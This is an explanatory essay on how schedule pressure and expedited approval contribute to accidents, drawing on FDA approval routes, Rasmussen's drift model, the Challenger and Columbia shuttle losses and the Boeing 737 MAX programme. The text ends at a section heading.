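# Schedule pressure and expedited approval as causes of accidents in safety-critical industries

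## What are schedule pressure and expedited approval, and how can they cause accidents?

Schedule pressure is pressure on people in an organisation to meet a deadline or an output rate. It can come from rivals, customers, budgets or managers. Expedited approval is any regulatory route that lets a company sell a product sooner, through a quicker review, by accepting less evidence, or both. Investigators have named hurry among the causes of accidents in spaceflight, aviation, oil drilling, shipping and medicine, and critics of fast drug approval suspect that it lets unsafe medicines through. It is harder to tell how much of the danger comes from speed than it appears from the accident reports.

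*Production Pressures* (Carayon, 2007) describes how schedule pressure contributed to a hospital accident. A 65-year-old man came in for electroconvulsive therapy, which he had received dozens of times. The scheduled anaesthetist had called in sick, and the hospital had no policy for covering absences. Staff asked a colleague who was already supervising three nurse anaesthetists in surgery. He protested, then agreed because the procedure usually takes less than ten minutes. In the rush, he took the wrong vial from the refrigerator and injected a muscle relaxant that lasts much longer than the usual one. The patient needed help to breathe for about half an hour but came to no lasting harm. Nobody had told the anaesthetist to cut corners, and Carayon thinks some of the pressure probably came from his own wish not to let the patient down.

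Expedited approval can mean that a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient with advanced cancer because it shrank tumours in a trial, before anyone knows whether it lengthens life. In the United States, such a drug may reach the market through accelerated approval, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts an early measure thought to predict benefit and requires the company to keep studying the drug after sale begins. Under priority review, FDA staff aim to decide sooner without lowering the standard of evidence. FDA's *Fast Track, Breakthrough Therapy, Accelerated Approval, Priority Review* describes both, along with two designations that help companies while a drug is still in development. According to that document, people confuse the four because every name implies speed. The confusion matters for safety because priority review leaves officials less time to examine the evidence,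 whereas accelerated approval lets them decide with less of it.

### What "too fast" can mean

When people complain that a project went too fast, they may mean that it took less calendar time. Project managers have two standard ways of shortening a schedule, which Pearson (2014), in *Pressed for time*, calls crashing and fast-tracking. Crashing means adding people or money, and fast-tracking means running tasks at the same time that would normally follow one another. Neither method has to remove checks from the plan, but both have drawbacks. Brooks' law, a saying among software engineers, holds that adding people to a late project makes it later, and a task that starts before the previous one is finished may rely on assumptions that turn out to be wrong.

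Moving too fast may also mean doing less work. The V-22 Osprey is a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its development flight tests began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from the auditors who work for the US Congress, reports that managers then cut one group of handling tests from 103 conditions to 49 to save money and make up time, and that pilots flew only 33 of those. The group included tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor that descends too quickly sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, linked that hazard to one of four V-22 crashes that together killed 30 Marines. It is unknown whether the missing flights would have prevented the crash, but they would have taught the Marine Corps more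 about how the aircraft behaves in vortex ring state.

The last meaning is having less time to learn from one use before the next. An organisation can do all the work it planned and still fly, drill or release again before anyone has understood what happened last time. CAIB, the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, found that NASA had made its analysis of one foam loss due after the planned launch of the next flight. NASA had not skipped any tests, but the interval was too short for the analysis to be of use.

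### From speed to accident

Speed harms nobody by itself. Something in the way people work has to change, and the accident literature describes five such changes.

Organisations under schedule pressure skip or shorten tests. Testing comes near the end of a project, so every earlier delay leaves less time for it. GAO found that managers of US weapons programmes also had reason to put off difficult tests, because a failure could make a project vulnerable to funding cuts.

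Staff under schedule pressure grow tired or take on too much. *Work Schedule Irregularity and the Risk of Work-Related Injury*, a study of Korean manual workers, reports more injuries among people who worked over 52 hours a week, and cites American research on construction workers in which the odds of severe injury roughly doubled above 50 hours. These figures count injuries to the workers themselves, but tired operators can also endanger other people. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* lists the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl among disasters that other researchers have attributed partly to long night-time hours.

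People discount warnings when heeding them would take time. In 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concluded that evidence available before the blowout indicated that valves in the well had probably failed to seal, and that nobody acted on it. The finding does not include a motive, but stopping to investigate would have taken rig time.

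Schedule pressure can lead an organisation to decide before it has the test results that should inform the decision. The Pentagon planned to decide on full production of the V-22 while further tests of vortex ring state were due to run into 2002, but the Secretary of Defense postponed the decision in December 2000. Auditors can easily miss this problem because the organisation does run the tests and can show the paperwork.

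Designers commit to a choice early to meet a deadline. Once a factory has its tools and customers have signed contracts, a change that would have taken an afternoon during design may take a year, and engineers are tempted to work around a fault instead of removing it. Critics have accused Boeing of doing this with its 737 MAX airliner.

### Rasmussen's model

These changes rarely come from one reckless decision. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) gave the best-known account of how they build up. He pictures an organisation as a point moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; beyond the second, the workload is more than staff will bear; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

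People have a good deal of freedom inside the space because no rulebook settles every detail of a job. Workers try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Overall, though, two pressures push the point towards the edge of safe operation. Managers reward whatever is cheaper, which pushes it away from bankruptcy, and workers prefer whatever takes less effort, which pushes it away from overload. Safety campaigns push back, but in Rasmussen's view they work only while somebody keeps them up, because the other two pressures never stop.

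The drift goes unnoticed because hazardous industries use several independent defences, so that one failure does no harm. Breaching one defence therefore has no visible effect, and the person who does it concludes that it was harmless. How close the breach comes to causing a disaster depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences, and no one person can see all of that.

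Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the loss to separate decisions about the ship's stability, the design of the berths, passenger numbers, lorry loads, crew working patterns and the timetable. Each came from people trying to run their own part of the business economically. Time pressure from operations management is one branch among many in Rasmussen's diagram. On this view, the act that sets off an accident matters little, because if the crew had avoided it, another slip would have caused an accident on another day.

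In Rasmussen's model, a wider safety margin will not last, because people adapt to it and use it up. He therefore favours finding out where the edge of safe operation lies, making it visible to those who work near it, and letting them practise recovering. He suggests that work close to a known edge may be safer than work behind a large margin that erodes unnoticed.

The model is persuasive but hard to test, because it gives no way to measure how far an organisation has drifted or to locate the edge before somebody crosses it. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) tries to measure drift in one narrow case, using the share of requests in a computer system that are repeat attempts after a failure. In two test runs the share was the same 16.67 per cent, against a limit of 50 per cent, but it was rising in one and falling in the other, so a single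 reading would have missed the drift. Krasnovsky has not yet shown that crossing such a limit leads to real failures, and the method does not measure organisational pressure, which drives the drift in Rasmussen's model.

### Why the cause is hard to prove

Rasmussen drew on court reports from the Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl disasters. Most evidence on this subject also comes from failures, which is a weakness because investigators seldom count how many tests successful programmes cut.

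Mother Jones' *BP Disaster was “Avoidable”* (2011) reported that the presidential commission on the Macondo disaster listed nine decisions that raised the risk of a blowout when safer alternatives were available, and that seven of them saved time. The commission declined to say whether anyone had cut corners on purpose. Drilling crews are always looking for ways to save time, and there is no matching list for the wells that did not blow out. If crews on safe wells made similar choices just as often, we can learn little from the seven decisions about what was different at Macondo.

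*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 papers, including a survey in which the delivery date had affected the development process in 93 per cent of failed projects. It also reports that 60 to 80 per cent of all software projects run late. Schedule pressure is therefore common in software projects generally, and the 93 per cent figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for projects that succeeded.

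Schedule pressure is not always harmful. CAIB wrote that aggressive schedules "are often a sign of a healthy institution". Kuutila and colleagues cite the ground crew of Apollo 13, who worked exceptionally well with almost no time, and an experiment in which professional accountants did better under time pressure while students did worse. Most of the stronger studies in their review found that output rose and quality fell under time pressure. Poor software quality is very different from a fatal accident, but the pattern is what we would expect from Rasmussen's model.

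After a blowout, hindsight makes the one warning that mattered stand out, but the engineers at the time saw it among many others that came to nothing. Wald and Shojania, in *Root Cause Analysis*, call accident investigations "in essence uncontrolled case studies" and add that fashion influences the findings. Investigators once tended to blame faulty equipment and now tend to blame staffing and management, and those who expect to find schedule pressure will usually find some.

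Fast projects may also differ from slow ones in ways other than speed. The FDA's quicker routes are for drugs that treat serious diseases, so the patients are sicker and more of them will come to harm whatever the regulator does. In one product development project that Kuutila and colleagues describe, the root cause of the pressure was a chronic shortage of staff, which could easily have caused mistakes even without a deadline. Poor quality can also cause schedule pressure, because a program full of defects takes longer to test and the project falls behind.

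### What better evidence looks like

The most useful addition is a comparison group of similar projects that did not hurry, judged by the same standard. Without one, even a large change is hard to interpret. Wald and Shojania describe a Texas hospital where reports of serious drug errors and reactions fell by 45 per cent after staff began to investigate each one systematically. But the effort followed a well-publicised death, which may have made everyone more careful anyway, and there was no second hospital for comparison.

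The number of uses matters as much. KUNC's *Panel spreads blame for BP oil rig explosion* (2011) reports that after Macondo, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, told reporters that companies had drilled over 42,000 wells in the Gulf. The point was fair, though it came from an interested party, because one disaster in 42,000 wells is a much lower rate than one in a hundred. But the total includes both shallow wells and deepwater ones like Macondo, so the relevant count is smaller. It also doesn't separate hurried wells from unhurried ones.

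Researchers can best test whether speed causes accidents when the reason for the speed is unrelated to the product's own risk. In the hospital case, the first anaesthetist's illness had nothing to do with how difficult the patient was to treat, so a researcher could compare errors on days when somebody called in sick with errors on ordinary days. Any difference would probably come from the strain on staff and not from the patients. Such cases are rare, and researchers have to search for them.

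Accident evidence can mislead readers who confuse hazard per step with hazard per year. Hazard per step is the chance of disaster from one unit of progress, such as one well, one launch or one new drug. Hazard per year is the chance of disaster in a year, which also depends on how many steps are taken. Suppose every well carries the same small chance of a blowout. A company that goes from ten wells a year to twenty will have about twice as many blowouts a year in the long run, although each well is as safe as before. If the company instead keeps drilling ten wells a year but drops a safety test from each, the yearly hazard rises because each well is riskier. Yearly accident counts can look the same in both cases, so the number of wells is needed to distinguish them.

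## What part did the launch schedule play in the loss of Challenger and Columbia?

NASA, the American space agency, lost two space shuttles in 113 flights. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven people aboard each shuttle died. Investigators used charts, meeting records and sworn testimony, and found schedule pressure both times but disagreed about its source. The effect of that pressure is harder to establish, because in both cases the fault that destroyed the shuttle had existed for years.

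### The joint and the cold

Two solid-fuel boosters supplied most of the thrust in the first two minutes of flight. The contractor Morton Thiokol made each booster's motor in steel segments in Utah, and workers in Florida stacked them upright. At each joint, a rim on one segment fitted into a slot on the next, with two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, to keep the burning gas inside.

After ignition, the pressure in the motor climbed to about 900 pounds per square inch in six-tenths of a second. It pushed the first O-ring across its groove and into the gap, which is how the joint sealed, but it also flexed the metal, widening the gap while the ring was still moving. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, thought the joint would probably hold if the rings seated within the first 170 milliseconds, but that a seal was no longer likely between 170 and 330 milliseconds.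 His testimony is in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

Cold made the O-ring slower to seal. Chilled rubber shrinks a little and presses less firmly against the metal. It also hardens, and Boisjoly compared sealing with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The grease around the ring thickens too.

Gas had got past the first ring on earlier flights. Engineers called this blow-by when it left soot behind the ring, and erosion when it ate into the rubber. The worst blow-by came on flight 51-C in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any previous launch. Inspectors found jet-black grease almost a third of the way around one joint. Since December 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as Criticality 1, meaning they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle.

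### The night of 27 January

High crosswinds stopped Challenger's launch a little after noon on 27 January. Managers agreed to try again the next morning, although forecasters expected about eleven hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit (around −5°C). Nobody at their meeting mentioned the boosters. In Utah, Thiokol engineers heard the forecast at about half past two, Florida time, and began preparing a case against launching.

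On a first call, at 5:45 p.m., they suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon of the next day. Judson Lovingood, a manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA from Alabama, took this as a recommendation to delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they had only raised some questions that needed looking into.

The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people in three places. Thiokol's engineers had faxed their charts, some of them handwritten, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, read out the conclusion that NASA should not launch until the O-rings reached 53°F, because nobody had experience of launching with colder ones. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, asked his counterpart at Thiokol, Joseph Kilminster, for a formal recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launch.

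NASA's managers challenged Thiokol's reasoning for recommending against the launch. Someone pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had shown blow-by at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to separate good flights from bad. They asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he could not. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that under such a rule the shuttle might not fly until April. He later accepted that he might have said something like this, but believed that only the people in the room with him in Florida had heard it.

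At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their sketches and photographs again and then gave up. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, said that the company had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, relying on tests in which an O-ring still sealed after technicians had cut large pieces out of it, and on the second ring as a backup. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. At 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launch.

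Neither Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, nor his superior in Washington learned of the argument. Mulloy phoned Aldrich half an hour after it ended to discuss the ships that would recover the spent boosters. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning, when the air temperature was about 31°F.

Lund said he changed his mind because Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove that it was not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that Thiokol could not have proved this, since five of the six joints held even on the fatal flight.

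No witness described an order to keep to the launch date. Boisjoly felt pressure in the tone of the call, while Mason said that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. The Commission found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". This was commercial pressure, but it was also schedule pressure, because the customer wanted to launch in the morning.

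The launch date had a more obvious effect at the pad. Staff normally drained the pad's water pipes before a freeze, but they could not do so with launch only hours away. They left the water trickling instead, and by morning thick ice covered the tower. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carried the crew), told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight, but worded this so guardedly that Aldrich did not take it as an objection. The ice did not cause the accident, but the Commission concluded that Rockwell had not had enough time to work the problem out.

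### A programme flying faster than it could afford

NASA's early plans for the shuttle included a flight every week. In 1985 the goal was 24 flights a year by 1990. The agency flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, but the Rogers Commission doubted it could have flown that many.

NASA wanted to fly the shuttle often for financial reasons. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the shuttle programme cost about $1.2 billion a year even with no flights, and each flight added only about $60 million. The average cost was therefore $360 million a flight at four flights a year, the number NASA managed in fiscal 1984, but would be $110 million at 24. NASA had promised its customers low prices, so it needed the higher rate, even though every extra launch raised its total costs.

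The launch rate exhausted workers. Overtime reached almost 28 per cent in some directorates at the Kennedy Space Center, the launch site in Florida, and many contract staff worked weeks of 72 hours or more. The House committee found that one team leader worked 60, 96.5, 94 and 80.8 hours in the four weeks that ended three days after the Challenger accident. On 6 January, during an attempt to launch the mission before Challenger's, tired operators mistakenly drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from the fuel tank. They were eleven hours into their third twelve-hour night shift. The countdown stopped with 31 seconds to go. If it had continued, the shuttle might not have reached orbit.

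Spare parts ran short as well. Of the roughly 300 parts Challenger needed, technicians took 45 from other orbiters, compared with an average of 14 a mission in 1984 and 1985. Each transfer required work on two spacecraft instead of one. The pace of flights only partly explained the shortage, because NASA had also cut $83.3 million from a spares and logistics budget of $285.3 million. Crew training was nearing its limit too. Two simulators could prepare crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year, and the astronaut Henry Hartsfield told investigators that somebody would soon have had to stand up and demand a delay.

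The overtime, the borrowed parts and the liquid oxygen incident did not cause Challenger's booster joint to fail. The House committee looked for damage or contamination from the stacking of the segments and found none that had contributed. The overtime and borrowed parts are still good evidence that NASA was heading for some kind of accident, and the liquid oxygen incident was nearly one.

### The results that came after the review

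One finding in the Commission's chapter on schedule pressure does bear on the joint. About two weeks before each launch, contractors and managers certified at a flight readiness review that every part of the shuttle was fit to fly. Challenger's review took place on 15 January, while the previous mission, 61-C, was still in orbit, so nobody could have learned anything from that mission.

Mission 61-C had been due to fly in December but slipped into the new year, close to Challenger's launch date. Inspectors finished examining its boosters on 19 January, four days after the review. They found erosion in a joint of the left booster and more O-ring damage in both nozzles. 61-C had also landed with badly damaged brakes, which mattered because Challenger was to be the first shuttle to land in Florida since another burst a tyre there in April 1985. The engineer responsible for the brakes heard of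 the damage on 27 January and learned how bad it was on 30 January, two days after the accident.

A higher flight rate leaves engineers less time to learn from each launch before the next one. Nine flights a year are about 40 days apart on average, and 24 are about 15 days apart. If engineers need five weeks to find and understand a fault, they finish before the next launch at nine flights a year, but at 24 two more crews have already taken off. In that case, the faster schedule raises the risk of each launch as well as the total risk per year.

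The late discovery of joint damage on 61-C was also relevant to the argument of 27 January. The joints had been at about 58°F at launch, cooler than on almost every earlier flight, so this was another case of damage in the cold. Marshall could still have considered it, because it had the information at its own review the day before Challenger's launch. But the information had missed the formal process, and nothing required anyone to reopen that process.

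More time would have helped only if people had treated the O-ring erosion as new information, and by then they did not. Aldrich reviewed the readiness reports after the accident and found that, from early 1985 on, their only mentions of erosion were that there had been another instance and that it was not a concern. The booster project did not log it as an anomaly. In July 1985, after gas had damaged a second O-ring in a nozzle, the project placed a formal constraint on launches, meant to stop flights until the problem was dealt with. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the damage on 61-C would probably have led to a seventh waiver.

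### Did the data already point to the danger?

NASA's best argument on the teleconference that cold was not the cause was that a flight at 75°F had also suffered O-ring damage. But both sides were comparing only the damaged flights, and because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, temperature appeared to matter little. They left out the flights that returned with clean O-rings. When those are included, all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had suffered heat damage to an O-ring, compared with only three of the far more numerous warmer flights.

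Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, went back to the full record in 1989. The University of Waterloo uses an extract from their paper to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from part of the data. They had usable records for 23 flights, each with six O-rings in the joints that mattered, and they counted how many rings had suffered on each flight. They then fitted a logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line with temperature:

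log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

Here p is the chance that a given ring suffers damage, t is the temperature, and a and b are numbers estimated from the flights. If temperature made no difference, b would be close to zero. The statisticians found strong evidence that temperature did make a difference. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to around 2 per cent.

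The 13 per cent estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates 22 degrees below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. The three authors also knew which part had failed and which variable to look at. But they needed no measurement that NASA and Thiokol lacked on 27 January. The rough count of cold and warm flights takes a few minutes by hand. It would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight, which Boisjoly could not answer that night, and the case for launching would have looked much weaker.

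Haste only partly explains why nobody did the calculation. The engineers had about six hours to prepare, and Lund remembered drawing up charts as the call was starting, which made it harder to notice that a table left out the good flights. But the sooty flight at 53°F had taken place a full year earlier, and the House committee said Thiokol had had many chances since then to get a minimum temperature into the rules. There was also little interest in the method. *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), an article in IEEE Spectrum, blames NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis and quotes a former head of reliability at the agency as saying that statistics "don't count for anything".

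### Whose pressure was it?

After the Challenger accident, rumours spread that someone outside NASA had wanted the shuttle in orbit, possibly so that the crew could appear during the President's State of the Union address. Everyone who had played a key part in the launch decision told the Rogers Commission under oath that there had been no outside pressure, and the Commission concluded that NASA alone had made the decision. It attributed the strain on the system to NASA's own schedule, which the agency had set without finding the resources to meet it.

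The House committee looked further back and reached a different answer. It found that Congress and the White House had together decided that the shuttle should carry most of the Western world's payloads at a competitive price, and that neither had seen how this was affecting safety. The committee counted itself among those responsible, an admission that deserves some weight because it had authorised the shuttle's funding and had an interest in leaving the blame with NASA. Its conclusion is compatible with the Commission's, which addressed whether anyone had pressured managers over one launch rather than who had wanted 24 launches a year.

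The Commission and the House committee do conflict on whether top managers would have stopped the launch if they had known more. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director testified that he would have stopped, but he said so after seven people had died. The House committee found no evidence that telling top managers about the teleconference would have changed anything. NASA headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the joint in August 1985 and had kept flying while it worked through a 27-month repair programme. The committee saw the fundamental failure as several years of bad technical judgement, and thought the schedule had done its damage long before the night of the teleconference. The August briefing is hard to dismiss, because managers who had accepted the joint then might well have accepted it again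 in January.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives the best account of how sensible people came to accept O-ring damage. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, a section of a NASA history volume, she calls this the normalisation of deviance. The shuttle's design allowed no O-ring erosion. When some appeared on the second flight, engineers studied it, worked out a safety margin and concluded that the joint could tolerate more. That judgement became the baseline for the next one. Sometimes several flights then had no damage, which suggested that a fix had worked. At other times the damage came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Later, damage was so common that it seemed normal.

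On this reading, people followed the procedures even under pressure to keep launch dates, and so felt sure they had done what safety required. Schedule pressure instead affected which problems got proper attention. NASA always stopped flying for an obvious threat, such as a cracked fuel duct on a main engine, but would not stop to investigate an ambiguous one that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Vaughan argues that even on the night before the Challenger launch, Mulloy believed the flight was safe, and so he was thinking about how a 53°F limit would affect all the other launches.

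Some of the evidence fits her account very well. Hardy would not have launched over Thiokol's objection, and when he consulted his own advisers during the break, they agreed with him. The launch constraint fits less well. Somebody at Marshall had judged the damage serious enough to block flights, and the same project then waived the constraint six times. The project may have acted in good faith, but the waivers look more like a choice than a drift.

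If Vaughan is right, the sworn denials are weak evidence about schedule pressure. People who have worked to a deadline for years may no longer see it as pressure and can truthfully say that nobody pressed them.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The impact broke the heat shield, and hot gas entered the wing during re-entry. In its summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) gave the organisational causes as much weight as the foam.

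Before Columbia was lost, the International Space Station was late and over budget, and the White House and Congress had told NASA to show that it could keep to a schedule and a budget or see construction stop early. According to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, the test date was 19 February 2004, when a shuttle was to deliver a section of the station known as Node 2. In a passage reproduced by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described NASA as "on probation" and said that managers brushed aside any suggestion that the date would be hard to meet. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the board's report on organisational causes, calls the deadline "an artificial requirement" in its introduction.

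*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Admiral Gehman, chairman of the Columbia investigation board, as saying that every manager denied any schedule pressure, while the workers, "to a person", said there was a lot of it. The disagreement could mean that managers had stopped noticing the pressure, that they were protecting themselves, or that workers found the deadline a convenient thing to blame.

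The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's formal statement of organisational causes, which Vaughan reproduces, lists "schedule pressures" along with compromises in the original design, years of tight budgets, shifting priorities and treating an experimental vehicle as routine. It does not rank these causes or mention the Node 2 date.

The clearest sign that the schedule affected decisions came during Columbia's flight. Engineers who had seen video of the foam strike wanted satellite pictures of the wing. To get them, the crew would have had to turn the orbiter, which would have lengthened the mission and probably delayed an important later launch. The manager who led the mission team was responsible for both schedule and safety, and she did not pursue the pictures. Vaughan sees the same pattern here as on the Challenger call. A manager already thought the problem harmless, so the next launch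 seemed to be at risk, and engineers again had to prove that a flight was unsafe. Vaughan's agreement with CAIB is not independent support, because she worked on the board's staff and largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents.

The Node 2 deadline cannot explain why NASA first tolerated falling foam, because that tolerance began twenty years before the deadline was set. Designers had expected damage to the heat-resistant tiles and had budgeted for replacing them, so when foam hit the tiles on the first flight in 1981, managers treated it as a maintenance problem. Worried engineers had written memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but Vaughan found no such memos about the foam.

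The shuttle made 87 flights in the fourteen or so years between its return to service after Challenger and the loss of Columbia, about six a year, compared with nine in 1985. But the programme had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and had cut staff and some of its own safety oversight. Schedule pressure depends on how much an organisation attempts with the money and people it has, so NASA put itself under a great deal of pressure even at two-thirds of the 1985 flight rate.

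### What a slower schedule would have changed

A short delay would have been the most useful one for Challenger. Thiokol first suggested waiting a few hours, then waiting for 53°F. By the statisticians' estimate, a launch at 60°F would have been about six times safer. NASA could have waited for that temperature whether it scheduled 24 flights a year or four. A lighter schedule would have made the delay easier to agree to, because fewer missions would have been queuing behind Challenger and a temperature limit would have blocked fewer of them.

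NASA could have made a bigger change by stopping flights to redesign the joint, and the House committee thought it might have done so months earlier without the pressure to fly. I think this is the strongest claim in either report about the schedule's effect, because stopping was the one option that the flight rate made very hard to choose. Under NASA's 27-month repair plan, the shuttle would have flown 20 to 34 more times with the old joint, at nine to 15 flights a year. If each flight carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 20 flights was about one in three, even if none launched in freezing weather. After the accident, the shuttle stayed on the ground for 32 months while NASA redesigned and tested its boosters.

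Flying less often would not by itself have removed the danger. The booster joint was badly designed from the start, and review panels inside and outside NASA had approved it. If NASA had flown four times a year and kept believing in its safety margin, the risk per year would have fallen, but the risk per launch would have stayed the same unless engineers had used the longer gaps to investigate the damage. The year after flight 51-C gives little reason to think they would have.

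In Columbia's case, a later launch date for Node 2 would have removed one reason for not requesting pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but NASA would still have treated foam loss as a maintenance issue. Flights were by then two months apart on average, which should have been enough time to study a foam loss before flying again, yet NASA set the deadline for one such analysis after the next launch. The Rogers Commission had seen the same problem in 1986 and had asked for a list of inspections that NASA must finish before the next flight. Extending this requirement to the analysis of any damage found would have delayed a launch only when something had gone wrong on the previous flight.

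## What part did commercial deadlines play in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents?

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice in its first two years of service, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Boeing built the MAX, the fourth generation of a 1960s airliner, to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Unlike NASA, which had largely set its own shuttle schedule, Boeing was under pressure from a competitor and from orders for thousands of aircraft. There is good evidence that its managers felt this pressure and passed it on, but much less that engineers ran out of time. The decisions most directly linked to the crashes came mostly from a promise to airlines about pilot training.

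### The software and the two crashes

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position on the wing, and in some conditions they made the aircraft less stable. Boeing dealt with this through software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots.

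The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single false reading could activate it. MCAS could also reset and push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2021), which regulates American aviation, listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the MAX.

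Boeing relied on pilots to stop a false activation of MCAS by treating it as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency, and cutting power to the stabiliser with two switches. FAA guidance assumes that pilots recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of telling the FAA.

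The fault behind the first crash appeared a day earlier. A mechanic in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX with a refurbished one. It gave false readings on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, told the crew to use the two switches, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. On 29 October a new crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

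On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to give false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

### Was the programme rushed?

The fullest account of the commercial pressure is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Over 18 months, the committee's staff collected about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen interviews. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, often in prosecutorial language. Its most useful parts are the Boeing emails, minutes and interviews, which readers can judge separately from the staff's conclusions.

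Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010. Boeing launched the MAX nine months later, shortly after American Airlines placed a large order with Airbus. The FAA certified the MAX as meeting safety rules on 8 March 2017, about five and a half years after its launch. The A320neo took about five years from launch to certification, the previous generation of the 737 about four, and the A330neo, a larger Airbus that also received new engines, a little over four. Judging by calendar time, which doesn't measure the amount of work involved, Boeing does not appear to have developed the MAX unusually fast.

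A programme of normal length can still feel late if a rival started first. Delay was also expensive. Boeing had nearly 4,700 orders for the MAX by October 2018. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each aircraft, or $624 million to $780 million a month at peak production.

In 2012 Boeing installed countdown clocks in the conference room where the programme's senior managers met. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, told the committee's staff that he wanted the clocks as an "excitement generator", but he also spoke of "the value of a day" and of a schedule that Boeing had to meet. Michael Teal, the chief engineer, remembered the clocks as a way to keep everyone on schedule. Boeing rewarded Teal with company stock after the first flight.

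The countdown clocks are evidence of what managers wanted their staff to think about, but not evidence that anyone skipped a test. They counted down only to the first time workers powered up an aircraft in the factory and to the first flight, in January 2016. Boeing made MCAS more powerful two months after that flight, when both countdowns had ended.

According to a Boeing presentation from July 2012, the company saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from the avionics regression tests, which check that a change to the electronics has not broken something that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight test support and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. It is hard to say how deep these cuts were without the total number of hours planned. The presentation also does not show that the missing hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS.

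### The promise of no simulator training

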